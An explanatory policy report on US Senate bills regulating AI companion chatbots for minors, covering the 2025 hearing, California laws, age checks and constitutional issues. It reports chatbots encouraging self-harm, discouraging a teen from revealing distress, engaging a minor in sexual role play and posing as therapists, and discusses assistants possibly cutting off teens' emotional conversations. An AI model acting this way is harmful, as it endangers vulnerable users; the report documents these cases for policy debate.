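# Federal bills on AI companion chatbots and minors: the GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the AI LEAD Act

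## The September 2025 Senate hearing and the events that led to the bills

The GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the AI LEAD Act are three bills that US senators introduced in September and October 2025 to address harm to minors from AI chatbots. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and enforce the ban through age checks, while the CHAT Act would require a parent's consent. The AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue AI companies under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. At a Senate hearing on 16 September 2025, three parents described what had happened to their sons.

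### What a companion chatbot is

An AI companion, or companion chatbot, is a chatbot that simulates friendship, romance, emotional support or therapy. On apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, the user picks or designs a character and can keep talking with it for months. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also run on large language models, software that produces replies based on patterns in a vast amount of text, but companies offer these assistants mainly for answering questions, writing and similar work.

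Companion apps and general assistants differ mostly in their intended purpose, but people don't always use them as intended. A teenager can open ChatGPT for chemistry homework and then tell it about a breakup, and the replies may be as warm and personal as those of any companion app. California lawmakers faced this problem in 2025 when they wrote two chatbot bills, SB 243 and AB 1064. The enacted text of SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that has human-like features and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts bots that people use only for customer service, productivity or technical help, so an assistant that teenagers also confide in arguably falls outside the exemption.

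AB 1064's definition sounded narrower. It covered chatbots that remembered the user's preferences, asked emotional questions without prompting, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. But the California Legislature's analysis, *Governor's Veto* (2025), states that the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate lasting relationships, and gives ChatGPT as the example.

### How many teenagers use them

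Senators at the hearing heard that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, a figure from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that also sponsored AB 1064. The group's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reported that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The research organization NORC surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. According to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of them came from a randomly recruited panel and 341 from a panel without random selection.

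The survey counted ChatGPT and Claude whenever teenagers used them "as companions", so respondents largely had to judge for themselves what qualified. Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots despite the definition in the question, but still thought the true number was large.

The figures are much lower when teenagers are asked about particular uses instead of a type of product. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. In the survey, 64% used chatbots, but only 16% had ever used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

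The newest data, from March 2026, are in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for the report, and 67% had used a chatbot. Among those who used AI of any kind, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of all the children surveyed. About 5% of AI users did so daily. Of the full sample, 56% would first take their feelings to a trusted adult, and 5% would first go to a chatbot.

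These surveys don't count users of dedicated companion apps separately, so they can't show how many there are. The 72% is best treated as an upper limit, since it includes anyone who tried a companion once and perhaps some who never did. For chatbots in general, the evidence suggests that the share of young people who use them for emotional purposes is between Pew's one in eight teenagers and the 2026 survey's one in three children.

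Parents underestimate their children's use of AI, but it is unclear by how much. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the senators that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. McClain and colleagues found a smaller gap, with about half of parents saying their teenager used chatbots.

### The hearing of 16 September 2025

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing as head of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Dick Durbin of Illinois was its senior Democrat. The official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), records sworn testimony from three parents and two experts.

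Matthew Raine, from Orange County, California, testified about his son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16. The family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. After Adam's death, they found months of conversations on his phone in which, by Raine's account, ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach". Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged Adam from letting his family see his distress. Senator Amy Klobuchar pointed out, citing Raine's written statement, that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline a number of times, but that the harmful conversation continued when he ignored the referrals.

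Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the version Adam had used. He called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said chatbots should not discuss suicide or self-harm with minors at all. He also said he would not want a 20-year-old to receive such replies, a concern that a remedy based on age alone would not address.

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to suicide in 2024. She testified that chatbots on Character.AI had drawn him into sexual role play and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him it was an AI or that he needed human help, and the platform had no way to alert an adult. The California Legislature reproduces one exchange in which the character objected to his talk of suicide, but did so while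 still playing a romantic partner. Garcia asked Congress to stop companies from releasing untested products to children, to make them disclose their research, and to require age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

The third parent, a mother from East Texas who testified as "Jane Doe", had not spoken publicly before. Her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months, she said, he was having panic attacks, harming himself and losing weight. She testified that the chatbot had encouraged the self-harm, turned him against the family's church, and described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. At the time of the hearing, he was living in a residential treatment center.

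Doe had used screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. Her experience weakens the argument for laws that rely on parental supervision, although requiring the company to get her consent first would have given her a warning she never got. She asked for safety testing and outside certification before release, and for families to have the right to go to court. She said Character.AI had forced her claim into private arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100.

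Torney described tests that Common Sense Media had run with Stanford Medicine, in which testers posed as 14-year-olds and talked to Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. He testified that only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide triggered appropriate help. He asked for "robust age assurance", limits on companions for minors, and liability when AI systems harm children, each of which matches a measure in at least one of the three bills. He also asked for mandatory safety testing and protection for the states' power to make their own AI rules. Klobuchar asked whether any witness favored stopping states from regulating AI, and none did.

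Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology strategy at the American Psychological Association, said teenagers might be especially vulnerable to chatbots because puberty makes the brain unusually sensitive to social feedback before self-control has matured. He added that chatbots that agree with almost everything deprive teenagers of practice with disagreement. He asked Congress to bar chatbots from posing as psychologists or therapists, require clear and repeated notice that the user is talking to an AI, ban the sale of minors' data, and settle who is liable when AI causes harm.

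No company appeared at the hearing. Hawley said he had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Meta and the other companies Hawley had asked declined. That morning, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a piece on teen safety, which Hawley held up and dismissed. Meta and OpenAI announced changes that month. According to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance, and OpenAI said it would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts.

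### What the evidence shows about cause

Because the companies did not attend, nobody in the room challenged the parents' accounts. The families have chat logs to support them, and Hawley displayed some of the messages to Doe's son. The logs are good evidence of what the software wrote to a child in distress, but nobody can tell from them what the child would have done without it. Raine said he believed Adam would be alive had ChatGPT answered differently at one point, and Doe said her son's first self-harm coincided with messages about it. Both claims are plausible, but a hearing could not settle either.

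Three cases also can't show how often chatbots harm minors. These families testified because their children had been seriously harmed, while teenagers whom a chatbot steered toward help would have had no reason to testify. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support.

The same survey found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey report cautions that AI use might make children lonelier, that lonely children might turn to AI more, or that something else might drive both. Prinstein, who was as alarmed as anyone on the panel, told Senator Katie Britt that the long-term effects "desperately" needed more research because the technology was new.

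Torney's tests avoid some of these difficulties because they examine the product directly and don't require knowing what happened in a particular child's mind. Together with the logs, they are strong evidence that widely available chatbots gave dangerous replies to users who presented as suicidal minors. It remains unproven that companions harm teenagers' mental health in general. This matters more for a bill that imposes a ban, which restricts even minors who come to no harm, than for one that allows lawsuits, which depend on evidence about one injured person.

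### California's decisions and the order of events

California's legislature passed both of its bills in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom acted on them on 13 October. He signed SB 243, which requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content that includes referrals to crisis services. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual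 exchanges, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Newsom vetoed it hours after signing SB 243, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. An industry coalition had similarly argued that no developer could rule out such replies from a general-purpose model, so companies could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18.

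Newsom promised to work on another bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119. OpenAI supported the bill, which is named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

It would be easy to read the federal bills as a response to the 2025 veto, but the dates mostly rule that out.

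| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September | Introduction of the CHAT Act |
| 16 September | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing |
| 29 September | Introduction of the AI LEAD Act |
| 13 October | Newsom signs SB 243 and vetoes AB 1064 |
| 14 October | Draft of the GUARD Act |
| 28 October | Introduction of the GUARD Act |

The CHAT Act also came before the hearing. The AI LEAD Act was already under way when the parents testified. Durbin described it in his opening statement, arguing that the quickest remedy was to give victims "a day in court", and Hawley closed the hearing with the same demand. Only the GUARD Act followed the veto, and because a draft was ready a day later, work on it had probably begun before Newsom decided. It would explicitly ban AI companions for minors, the kind of ban Newsom feared AB 1064 would cause unintentionally.

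## The GUARD Act: a ban for minors enforced by age checks

Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062) in October 2025 with five cosponsors. By May 2026 it had 19 cosponsors, of whom 13 were Democrats and six were Republicans.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 at a markup, a meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, reports that the vote was unanimous and that parents of children harmed by chatbots were in the room. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed* gives the count as 22–0 and quotes Hawley's complaint about a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The committee replaced the whole text with a substitute that Hawley had drafted, so descriptions of the bill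 from 2025 are now wrong in several places.

The bill then went onto the Senate's calendar of bills ready for a floor vote, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us (*GUARD Act*). Senate leaders don't have to hold a vote on bills on the calendar. Hawley demanded that the majority leader, John Thune, hold one immediately, and threatened to force one. The bill was still waiting in late June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. There is no sign that the full Senate has voted since. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) didn't include the GUARD Act among the child-safety measures that senators hoped to pass before the end of the session. A bill by Hawley and Durbin on lawsuits over online sexual exploitation had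 been included in the annual defense bill.

### What the bill requires

The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines an "artificial intelligence chatbot" as any service or application that takes open-ended input and generates replies that weren't fully written in advance. The definition excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't respond on topics beyond a narrow purpose.

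An "AI companion" is a chatbot that simulates a "sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user and also does at least one of the following:

- shows persistent signs of affection or attachment toward the user, or engages in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures
- keeps up an identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity".

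Anyone who wanted to use a companion would need an account. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account and unfreeze it only after confirming that the user was an adult. New users would go through the same check when they signed up. Companies would also have to repeat the check "periodically", but the bill sets no interval.

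To verify a user's age under the bill, companies could accept a government identity document, age information from a bank, device or app store account if that information came from verified identification, or any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether someone is an adult. The process would have to give "reasonable certainty" about the user's age. Asking for a birth date would not be enough, and a company could not assume that a user is an adult just because they share an internet address or device with an adult in the household.

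The company must bar a user from its companions when the check identifies that user as a minor, so its duty depends on the result of the check. If a 15-year-old passed a reasonable check using an older brother's license, the company would probably not have broken the ban. But an adult who couldn't produce acceptable evidence would stay locked out.

The bill would also require every consumer chatbot, companion or not, to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI. These chatbots could not claim to be human when asked, and they could not pose as therapists, doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals. They would also have to tell users, at the start and at regular intervals, that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Mitch Prinstein requested much of this at the 2025 hearing.

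Two new crimes would apply to all chatbots as well. A company would commit an offense by offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that solicits, induces or coerces them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew about this behavior or recklessly disregarded it. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term.

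The US Attorney General could seek court orders and civil penalties, also up to $250,000 per violation, for breaches of the age-check, disclosure and access rules. State attorneys general could sue too, but only for court orders. Families could not sue under the statute themselves, because the bill creates no private right of action. The bill expressly leaves in force any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users, so it would set a national minimum. Its effect on state laws that let minors use companions with safeguards, such as California's SB 243, is less clear.

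### What the committee changed

The bill as introduced, which Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) reproduces, would have required almost every chatbot to check users' ages. The ban for minors covered only companion chatbots, but a student using ChatGPT for algebra would still have needed a verified account.

| Provision | Introduced text, October 2025 | Committee version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
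| Accounts and age checks | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| Test for a companion | Its design encourages or facilitates simulated emotional interaction, friendship or therapy | Its behavior toward the user |
| Accepted evidence of age | Government ID or another reliable, accurate method | Adds bank, device and app store accounts |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
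| Sexual content offense | Chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct or shows them such material |
| Self-harm and violence offense | Users of any age | Minors only |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General | Subpoena power and broad rulemaking | No subpoena power in the bill, and narrower rulemaking |

The committee also limited the duties to those who make a chatbot publicly available to consumers. The earlier version covered anyone who owned or operated one, and its criminal offenses also applied to designers and developers. A new provision bars companies from using age-check contractors with close ties to a "covered nation", a category in defense law that includes China and Russia. Another keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

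Most of these changes narrow the bill. One limits the self-harm offense to minors, despite Matthew Raine's concern for young adults. Under the introduced text, a company could have committed a crime if its chatbot encouraged a 20-year-old's suicide, but the committee version would not cover that case.

### Three products under the definition

A romantic role-play app clearly meets the bill's companion test. Its characters express affection over weeks or months, keep a stable persona and present themselves as fictional people. They satisfy both parts of the test, although either would be enough. The bill would therefore require the app to bar minors.

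General assistants such as ChatGPT are much harder to classify. An assistant that describes itself as an AI model probably isn't posing as a sentient being or a fictional character, though "social entity" is vague enough to be disputed. The wording about emotional disclosures is more likely to cover it. If a teenager writes about a breakup and the assistant answers with sympathy, it has engaged with an emotional disclosure, and a court could find that it simulated an emotional interaction. If the word "sustained" applies only to the relationship and not to the interaction, one such conversation might be enough to meet the definition.

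The committee's definition may cover more assistants than the original. Under the introduced text, a company could have defended itself by showing that it designed its product for work and study. That defense is weaker under a test based on behavior. Companies know that such wording matters. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

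The bill usually wouldn't cover a shop's customer-service bot, because a bot that can discuss only orders and returns isn't legally a chatbot. But many shops build their bots on general language models, which customers can sometimes get to talk about other things. The exemption might not apply to those bots, and they would then have to show users the disclosures. To count as a companion, a bot would also have to simulate a relationship or emotional interaction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that a bot trained to respond kindly to frustrated customers might qualify. That reading seems strained, since complaining about a late parcel is hardly an emotional disclosure, but the text doesn't rule it out.

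These cases bear on the most common complaint about the bill, that it covers too much. Roll Call reported that NetChoice, a technology industry group, called it an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" before the markup, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported similar criticism from civil liberties groups. The sponsors' main reply is the rewritten text. EFF still opposes the bill but accepts that the changes address some of its broadest concerns. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about general assistants, which far more teenagers use than romantic role-play apps.

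### Useful tools and the role of parents

ITIF argues that companions can serve young people as tutors, coaches and therapists, and that most young people treat them as a tool and don't mistake them for a friend. Hawley says the bill doesn't ban children from chatbots, a claim ITIF reports and disputes. On tutoring, Hawley has the stronger argument. A chatbot can explain fractions without claiming to be fond of the pupil, and the committee version would let a minor use it with no age check. It might not allow the same for a tutor with a cartoon persona and a long memory of the child.

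The objection is stronger for emotional support. Since an exchange about a teenager's feelings could make an assistant count as a companion, a cautious company might program it to end such conversations with minors. That would prevent some of the harm parents described at the hearing, but it could also cut off a teenager whom the assistant would have directed to a counselor. EFF expects the penalties to encourage such caution, especially among small developers, who might block younger users entirely or remove conversational features. Governor Newsom had the same worry about AB 1064.

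The bill also has no exception for parents who want their child to use a companion. EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. ITIF adds that a single rule for all minors does not account for the difference between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old. A longer ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms instead of bans and age verification.

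Parental controls work only if companies build them well, and the sponsors don't trust companies to do so. Richard Blumenthal, the lead Democratic sponsor, said at the markup that he was "done with 'trust us'" after the experience with social media, according to his office. Jane Doe's experience with parental controls somewhat supports this view, but it doesn't show that an informed parent should have no say, and the CHAT Act would let parents decide.

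### Identity data and the accuracy of age checks

Companies would have to check adults' ages too in order to identify minors. EFF points out that millions of Americans lack current government ID or an account at a major bank, and that others may give up a service rather than hand over identity documents. NetChoice warned that companies would store sensitive data in "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals to exploit".

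The sponsors' reply is in the bill's data rules. Companies and their contractors could collect only the minimum data needed, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell or share it. They could keep it no longer than "reasonably necessary" to verify age or maintain compliance. Letting companies keep data to maintain compliance leaves room for long storage, because a company that must repeat its checks and prove that it did so has a reason to keep records. The ban on sharing is also hard to reconcile with the permission to use contractors, who may need to send the result of a check back to the company.

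ID photos collected for age checks can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review users' appeals over their age. Encrypting the photos in transit would not have prevented a breach of stored images, but deleting them promptly would have limited it.

Other forms of age assurance, the broader category that includes age verification, need less identity data but are less accurate. In a 2024 evaluation of software that estimates age from a face, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the average error on a set of visa photos had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces. An error of three years can make a 16-year-old look 19. A company can guard against this by admitting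 people without an ID only if their estimated age is 25 or more, but many adults in their late teens and early twenties would then still have to provide identity data.

The bill's "commercially reasonable" clause might allow companies to estimate a user's age from their face. EFF describes the permitted methods as tied to real-world identity, which is true of the bill's specific examples but not necessarily of this catch-all. The bill sets no maximum error rate, so the Attorney General and the courts would have to decide how much error "reasonable certainty" allows.

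On 29 October 2025, the day after the GUARD Act was introduced, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it capped their chat time, starting at two hours a day. It kept other features for them, such as tools for making stories and videos, and said it would estimate users' ages with its own model and outside services. This is close to what the bill would require, and it shows that a company built around companions can drop its main product for minors without a federal order. The company published no error rate with the announcement, so it isn't clear from it how many minors kept access because they were classified as adults.

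OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a restricted version. In January 2026 it began predicting users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active, how long the account has existed and the age they gave. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get less graphic violence and no sexual or romantic role play. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access with a selfie or ID. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. That error rate would be hard to call reasonable certainty under the GUARD Act, although it does less harm when the restricted version is only one of several protections.

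ITIF also notes that young people can easily get around many verification methods. A ban would probably still reduce use, since many teenagers won't bother to borrow an ID, but those most attached to a companion have the strongest motive to get around the checks.

### The First Amendment

ITIF predicts that the ban would fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral, meaning that it applies because of the message expressed. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it. The sponsors prepared for that test with findings in the bill that describe the protection of children from companions as "a compelling governmental interest". The committee's narrower age-check rule should help with tailoring, but a court would still judge both points for itself.

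Opponents can draw on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that games are protected speech, that interactivity doesn't change this, and that the state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, which did not meet the burden of proof. The Court also faulted the law for singling out games among violent media and for letting any parent buy the games for a child.

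The survey evidence on AI use and loneliness is also only correlational. The government could answer that it has logs in which a product encouraged a particular child's self-harm, a kind of evidence California lacked. But these logs support a rule against dangerous replies more directly than they support a ban on affectionate ones.

*Brown* also concerned works whose creators had chosen the words and images. A chatbot generates its replies during the conversation, and often no person has chosen or foreseen them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that such output is speech. If courts decide that it is not speech, the government could defend the ban as product regulation. Opponents would reply that users have their own right to receive information, and that the bill identifies companions partly by the content of their replies,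 such as "responses suggesting affection".

The government's best precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted 6-3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. It requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority reasoned that because Texas could lawfully keep this material from minors, it could use ordinary means to do so, and the burden on adults who had to prove their age was only incidental.

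That reasoning depends on the type of content. States have long had the power to keep sexual material from minors when it is obscene by the standards for their age, but no comparable rule exists for a friendly conversation about school or loneliness. Neither court case settles whether minors have a right to that conversation. If they do, *Paxton* doesn't justify an age check designed to stop them from having it, but the check becomes much easier to defend if they don't, perhaps because the output isn't speech.

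*Paxton* gives more support to the part of the bill about sexual content, especially now that the committee has replaced "poses a risk" with wording about what the chatbot does. If a court struck down the companion ban, the severability clause would keep the two crimes and the disclosure rules in force.

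## The CHAT Act and later bills: parental consent and parental controls

Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act (S. 2714) in September 2025. It would let minors use companion chatbots if a parent consented. Other senators have since proposed different forms of parental control. Husted's second version, from July 2026, no longer requires a parent's consent before a minor starts using a companion chatbot.

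### What the CHAT Act requires

The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that exists for the "primary purpose" of simulating emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. This definition depends on the product's purpose, whereas the GUARD Act's depends on how the chatbot behaves. Replika and Character.AI probably meet the CHAT Act's definition, but ChatGPT probably doesn't because OpenAI offers it mainly for other purposes.

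*Breaking Down The CHAT Act* (Sparzynski and Frei, 2025) argues that the definition could extend to ChatGPT, Gemini and even language-learning apps, since nearly all chatbots involve some humanlike interaction. But a product can involve humanlike interaction without that being its primary purpose. If the definition includes only products with that primary purpose, the bill would have covered the app that Sewell Setzer and Jane Doe's son used, but not the one Adam Raine used.

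Every companion user would need an account, and companies would have to check the age of each account holder with a "commercially available" method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". They would freeze existing accounts until the users passed the check. If the check identified a user as a minor, the company would have to:

- link the account to a parental account, which it must also verify
- get verifiable parental consent before the minor could use the companion
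- tell the parent immediately about any conversation in which the minor expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm
- block the minor from any companion that engages in sexually explicit communication, even if the parent had consented to companion use.

Companies would have to show all users, including adults, a notice that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every 60 minutes. They would also have to monitor conversations for suicidal thoughts and show the number of a suicide hotline. Senator Husted's office describes the hotline rule as applying to "any user" in *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025), but the bill defines suicidal ideation as something a minor expresses, so the rule probably wouldn't help adults.

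The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the law as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general could also sue and recover damages for residents, whereas the GUARD Act would let them seek only court orders. Families could not sue under the law.

A company could avoid liability if it had relied in good faith on the age information a user gave, followed the FTC's guidance and met accepted standards for age checks. The bill makes this a defense to any violation, not only to mistakes about age. A company with a good age check might therefore try to use the defense after failing to alert a parent, but it would still have to show that it had followed any FTC guidance on alerts.

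Apart from the rule on sexual content, the bill does little to control what a companion chatbot tells a child. For example, it doesn't prohibit a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. A parent who consented would give the child access to much the same product as before, usually without knowing how it responds in a crisis.

### Proving that an adult is the parent

An identity document shows who an adult is, but usually not whose parent they are. A company that wanted firm proof might ask for a birth certificate or custody order, which some foster families and separated parents would struggle to supply. A coalition of free-market and digital rights groups objected in September 2025 that children would have to give IDs or biometric data to companies that might misuse them. Sparzynski and Frei add that evidence of guardianship would make the collected data even more sensitive. They cite a leak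 that exposed intimate conversations and content from 400,000 users of two companion apps. That leak included no identity documents or family records, but a similar leak might include them if the law required companies to hold them.

The bill would limit the collection and storage of age information to what is "strictly necessary" for age checks, consent and compliance records. That rule refers only to age information, so it doesn't clearly cover documents that prove parenthood.

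Companies could ask for less data than a custody order contains. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 law, already requires online services to get verifiable parental consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. Under that law, the FTC accepts methods such as a signed form, a payment card transaction or a video call with trained staff. These methods mostly show that some adult agreed, and that adult could be an older sibling or a friend's parent. The CHAT Act doesn't define "verifiable parental consent", so the FTC's guidance would probably determine how much proof is enough.

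Supporters consider the risk to children serious enough to justify the checks. The founder of Count on Mothers, an advocacy group that backs the bill, said 97% of US mothers wanted the federal government to make technology companies prevent and reduce harm to minors. That figure measures support for regulation in general, so it doesn't show how many mothers would give a chatbot company proof of their relationship to a child.

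### Alerts about suicidal thoughts

The parents' testimony in 2025 is the strongest argument for alerts. An alert could have reached a parent who knew nothing of the conversations, whereas the hotline referrals that Adam Raine ignored depended on a child in crisis deciding to call someone.

But a teenager who knows that the software will report such thoughts may stop mentioning them, or move to a chatbot the law doesn't cover, which might include ChatGPT under the CHAT Act's definition. Nobody has good evidence of how often this would happen. Few children in the 2026 Common Sense Media survey said they would take their feelings to a chatbot first, so this might affect a small group, but that group could include many of the teenagers who have no adult they trust.

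A teenager might be suicidal because of abuse at home, or because they fear what their parents would do if they learned that their child is gay. The CHAT Act would still require the chatbot company to notify the parent immediately. It makes no exception for danger at home, and it would require the same notice for a passing remark about self-harm as for a plan for suicide.

In June 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855), which has a more careful rule on alerting parents. The bill would require risk assessments, independent audits and parental settings, and companies would have to treat users as children until they verified that the users were adults. Companies would have to alert a parent whose account was linked to a child's when the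 child was at imminent risk of suicide or suffered certain other harms, unless there was a reasonable basis to believe that an alert was not in the child's best interest. They would also have to tell the child, when the accounts were linked, that the parent might receive such alerts.

The exception addresses the danger of a hostile parent, but it would be hard to apply. The FTC would determine what counts as a reasonable basis, but it can't review each case while a child is in crisis, so companies would need general rules and software that can recognize signs of abuse in a conversation. Telling children about the alerts is fairer than reporting them without warning, though it may make them more guarded. California's SB 1119, which requires alerts about threats of self-harm, should eventually provide some evidence on how children respond.

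### Family accounts in the CHATBOT Act

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) on 28 April 2026 with Curtis, Schiff and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026) covers general assistants as well as companion chatbots. It excludes educational products and chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service.

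It also applies only to services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. This could exempt Meta AI inside Instagram, because Instagram is mainly a social network. That would be a large gap, given Common Sense Media's test results for Meta AI.

Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account controlled by a parent. For teenagers aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent, get verifiable consent and offer a family account. If the parent consented but didn't want a family account, the settings would stay fixed at their most protective level.

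In a family account, parents could limit the child's time, turn off rewards and notifications, block purchases, and decide how long the chatbot could use information from the child before deleting it. They could also read the full record of conversations and use tools to analyze it "at scale". Cruz said at the bill's introduction that chatbots had left many parents "in the dark", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*.

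Full access could have helped the Raines, but it is much more intrusive than an alert. A parent could read a 17-year-old's questions about sex, religion or violence at home, and the introduced text does not require the company to tell the teenager that the parent has this access.

In an EFF post, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". This criticism is partly fair. Parents with a family account would have real choices about settings, but they could not let a 17-year-old open an account without completing the consent process, and parents who declined a family account could not relax the settings.

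The bill intrudes less on privacy than the CHAT Act. It doesn't require age verification, and it explicitly allows companies to confirm a family relationship without government ID. Its duties apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, or when a reasonable person in its position would have known. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that users would still have to verify their age to get access. The text doesn't make this a legal requirement, but companies unsure of what they "should have known" may well check ages to protect themselves. Those that don't check will miss many teenagers who lie about their birth date.

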